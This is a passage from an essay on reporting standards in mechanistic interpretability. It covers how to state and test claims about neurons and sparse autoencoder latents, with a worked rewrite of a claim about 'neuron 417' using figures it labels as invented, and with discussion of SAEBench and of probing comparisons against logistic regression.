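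The five claims are ordered by how much evidence each usually needs. A stronger claim doesn't guarantee the weaker ones, because they can be about different properties of the component. The "John" neuron, for instance, may play a single causal role even though its inputs have no single meaning. So a researcher who has shown one of the claims should name it and not assume the others.

The step from showing that a feature has one meaning to showing that it has one causal role is the easiest to underestimate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods for finding features on concepts known in advance. A feature typically responded to only one concept, but steering with it often affected many, even though the features hardly interacted with one another. Evidence that a feature responds to one concept is therefore only weak evidence that steering with it will affect that concept alone.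 The study also found that each concept was spread over many features, so switching off one feature may leave most of a concept in place.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support, because it is a claim that no exceptions exist. Suppose a researcher examines $n$ randomly chosen firings and the description fits all of them. If a fraction $p$ of firings were exceptions, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So 300 firings without an exception rule out, with 95% confidence, an exception rate above about 1%.

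For a neuron that fires a million times a day, that limit still allows 10,000 exceptions a day. It also applies only to the kind of text sampled, and an attacker would choose a different kind.

A more convincing test is to rebuild the component from its description. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Cammarata and others replaced parts of an image-recognition network's curve detector with simple handmade versions. If a replacement works as well as the original across many inputs, the description can't have left out much that matters on those inputs. The test is practical for a curve detector because people can write down the rule, but a rule for legal language would be hard to write.

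### Rewriting the claim about neuron 417

The 92% in the opening claim could be a share of the neuron's activation over some text or of its output vector's squared length. The claim doesn't give the formula, the dictionary or the number of entries, so a reader can't tell whether 92% is impressive. "Encodes" could mean any of the last four claims in the table, and "legal language" could cover anything from contracts to a newspaper report of a trial. The claim also leaves out the text, activation range, baseline, intervention, exceptions and how many neurons the researchers looked at before choosing this one.

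Suppose the researchers return to their notes, read a random sample of firings and run an ablation. They could then write (all the figures are invented):

> Sixteen J-lens words capture 92% of the squared length of neuron 417's output vector, compared with 9% for random dictionaries of the same size. We chose this neuron because it scored highest of the 500 we examined, which had a median of 31% and a middle half between 22% and 43%. We sampled 200 firings from its whole positive range on English web text, of which 150 were in legal text, 38 in the rules of games and 12 in neither. We provisionally label the neuron "formal rules", but we chose this label after reading the examples and have not tested it on new text. Switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.04 on legal text, 0.03 on the rules of games and less than 0.01 on other text. We cannot explain the 12 remaining firings and have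 not tested other languages.

The revised report keeps the 92% figure but makes clear that it describes the output vector of an unusually good neuron. The researchers changed the label because a quarter of the firings had nothing to do with law. The new label, "formal rules", covers 94% of the firings, up from 75%, but the researchers admit that they broadened the concept to raise the figure. A second sample would show whether the broader label still fits.

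The new version leaves out the claim that the neuron detects legal text. The neuron fired on all 200 of the researchers' examples, so they can use those examples to find false alarms but not misses. To support the claim, they would also need to collect legal passages and measure how often the neuron doesn't fire on them.

In an abstract, "Neuron 417 fires mainly on formal rules in English web text" is enough, as long as the details appear in the body of the paper.

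### Norms that researchers have already proposed

Several groups have proposed parts of this list. They agree most on the need to test a description after writing it. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat an initial description as a hypothesis, and consider it regrettably common in the field to treat one as a conclusion. They suggest several kinds of test:

- predicting activations, or the effects of an intervention
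- predicting unusual failures, or constructing an input that causes one
- replacing part of the network with a handmade version
- trying the method on a network whose workings are already known
- using the description to achieve a practical goal, ideally better than other methods can

Two methods of description can disagree about a component without refuting the hypothesis if one describes the component's inputs and the other its output, as with the "John" neuron. Sharkey and colleagues count such disagreement as a refutation, which is too strict in these cases.

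Feldhus and Kopf, who survey written descriptions of model components, regard tests of a component's effect on the output as the most rigorous kind. They call for "stress tests" on hostile or unfamiliar text and a shared benchmark of components with agreed descriptions. They also suggest studying the language models that write the descriptions, since these might be biased towards simple labels, such as the names of cities, and miss grammatical relationships.

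*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* offers a framework for defining monosemanticity, meant to clarify what evaluations and interventions can establish and to improve how researchers report claims about it. If the two criteria it uses to define monosemanticity are right, anyone who calls a unit monosemantic should name the causal variable it represents and the level of detail at which splitting it stops helping. A researcher who has only coherent examples or a short description should say so.

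SAEBench has done the most to standardise the calculations. Its eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, unlearning (removing knowledge of one subject without damaging others) and targeted probe perturbation. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one category damages only that category's classifier.

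Karvonen and colleagues also advise researchers to train several SAEs, averaging between 20 and 200 active latents, and to compare them with baselines trained the same way. Many of the scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a new design can seem better just because its SAE was more or less sparse than the others. They advise against combining the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs.

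SAEBench scores whole SAEs, so a good average doesn't support a claim about a single latent. None of its metrics counts how many meanings a latent has at a stated level of detail. Its supervised tests cover only concepts with labelled data, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small fraction of what a model represents.

#### What researchers do in practice

Feldhus and Kopf come closest to measuring what researchers do in practice, with a list of the evaluation methods used in 20 studies. Twelve test whether a description predicts activations or behaviour, and seven use human judgement. Only three test a component's effect on the output, and only two ask people to rate whether a component has one meaning or several. The list covers only evaluation methods, so it doesn't show how many studies stated their sampling, activation range or grain.

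Feldhus and Kopf see signs of improvement in newer frameworks, which combine several kinds of test. Sharkey and colleagues are less encouraging about practical tasks. They report that it is still relatively uncommon for researchers to compare their method fairly with others on tasks they didn't pick to suit it.

In their 2026 work on neurons, Tigges and colleagues covered several items on the checklist, including the activation range and a random baseline. They did not cover the choice of text, and testingthewaters complained about this omission.

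### If a component is useful, does its meaning matter?

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by its practical results. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* at ICML 2026 made the debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" a theme. A pragmatist could argue that if a latent detects harmful requests better than anything else, it hardly matters whether it has one meaning.

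Kantamneni and colleagues ran the kind of test recommended here. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on a front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used the latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The baselines applied five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, directly to the model's activations.

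Comparing methods by their best test scores could make SAEs look better than they are, because someone who tries many SAEs will sometimes get the top score by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with SAE probes among the available methods and one without. Each chose a method for each task using validation data, then applied it once to the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner with SAE probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average than the other.

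SAEs also gave no improvement on average when data were scarce or unbalanced, although they might be expected to help more there, since a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they didn't help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

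An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the difference to the choice of baseline:

| What the SAE probe reads | Baseline | Share of tasks the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each latent's maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better in validation | Last token, or a probe that learns how much weight to give each token | 8.7% |

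The middle row makes SAEs look much better, but only because the SAE probe sees the whole text and the baseline doesn't.

Chanin cites other negative results for SAEs. In one study, they were worse at steering than ordinary prompting, and a Google DeepMind report describes a similar result on a safety-related probing task. The 113 datasets have also been used for a probing benchmark, which was the most reliable of the tests Chanin audited, although it still separated variants of one design poorly.

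The introduction to a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 calls SAEs a valuable tool. Kantamneni and colleagues don't reject SAEs, and they point out that probing is only a proxy for usefulness and that even a model's true features might give a probe just a small advantage. So when SAEs lose to logistic regression, that doesn't show their latents are unclear.

These results are a good reason to choose tools by how they perform, but what a latent responds to still matters. One latent in the study distinguished text by people from text by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Anyone who deleted the last character could fool a company that used this latent to detect AI writing. The test score didn't reveal this problem, which someone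 found by looking at what the latent responded to.

The same study shows that SAEs weren't necessary for this. Logistic regression had learned the same cue, and applying the classifier to millions of tokens of other text showed that it responded most to punctuation. To predict whether any detector, including a single neuron, will still work on inputs that don't resemble the test set, people need to know what it responds to.

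### Standards and exploratory work

A more practical objection is that a fixed checklist would slow down exploratory research. Someone who notices an odd neuron shouldn't need a random baseline, an ablation and a second dataset before telling anyone.

Researchers can report a result without a baseline, an intervention or a search for exceptions, which take the most work, provided they write "not tested" for each one they haven't done. In its June 2026 update, Anthropic gives a general warning for a whole collection of results, asking readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". Such a warning takes one sentence. Saying how many neurons the researcher looked at, on what text and over what range takes perhaps two more.

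A general warning often gets lost when other people quote the result. Putting the most important limit in the same sentence as the number helps, because people who copy the number will probably copy the limit too. For example, "about 90% of the 50 neurons I read" is harder to misquote than "about 90% of neurons" with a caveat three paragraphs later.

A better argument against fixed standards is that the standard itself can be wrong. Two of SAEBench's eight metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed several of Chanin's checks. At some settings, SAEs scored lower on both metrics the longer they trained. A journal that had required a good score on either would have rewarded worse SAEs. Cammarata's doubts about a single cleanliness score partly reflect the same concern.

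If a metric turns out to be flawed, a paper that reports the metric's formula, the sample and the failures is still useful, because someone else can recalculate the result. This is a reason to standardise what researchers disclose but let them choose their metrics.
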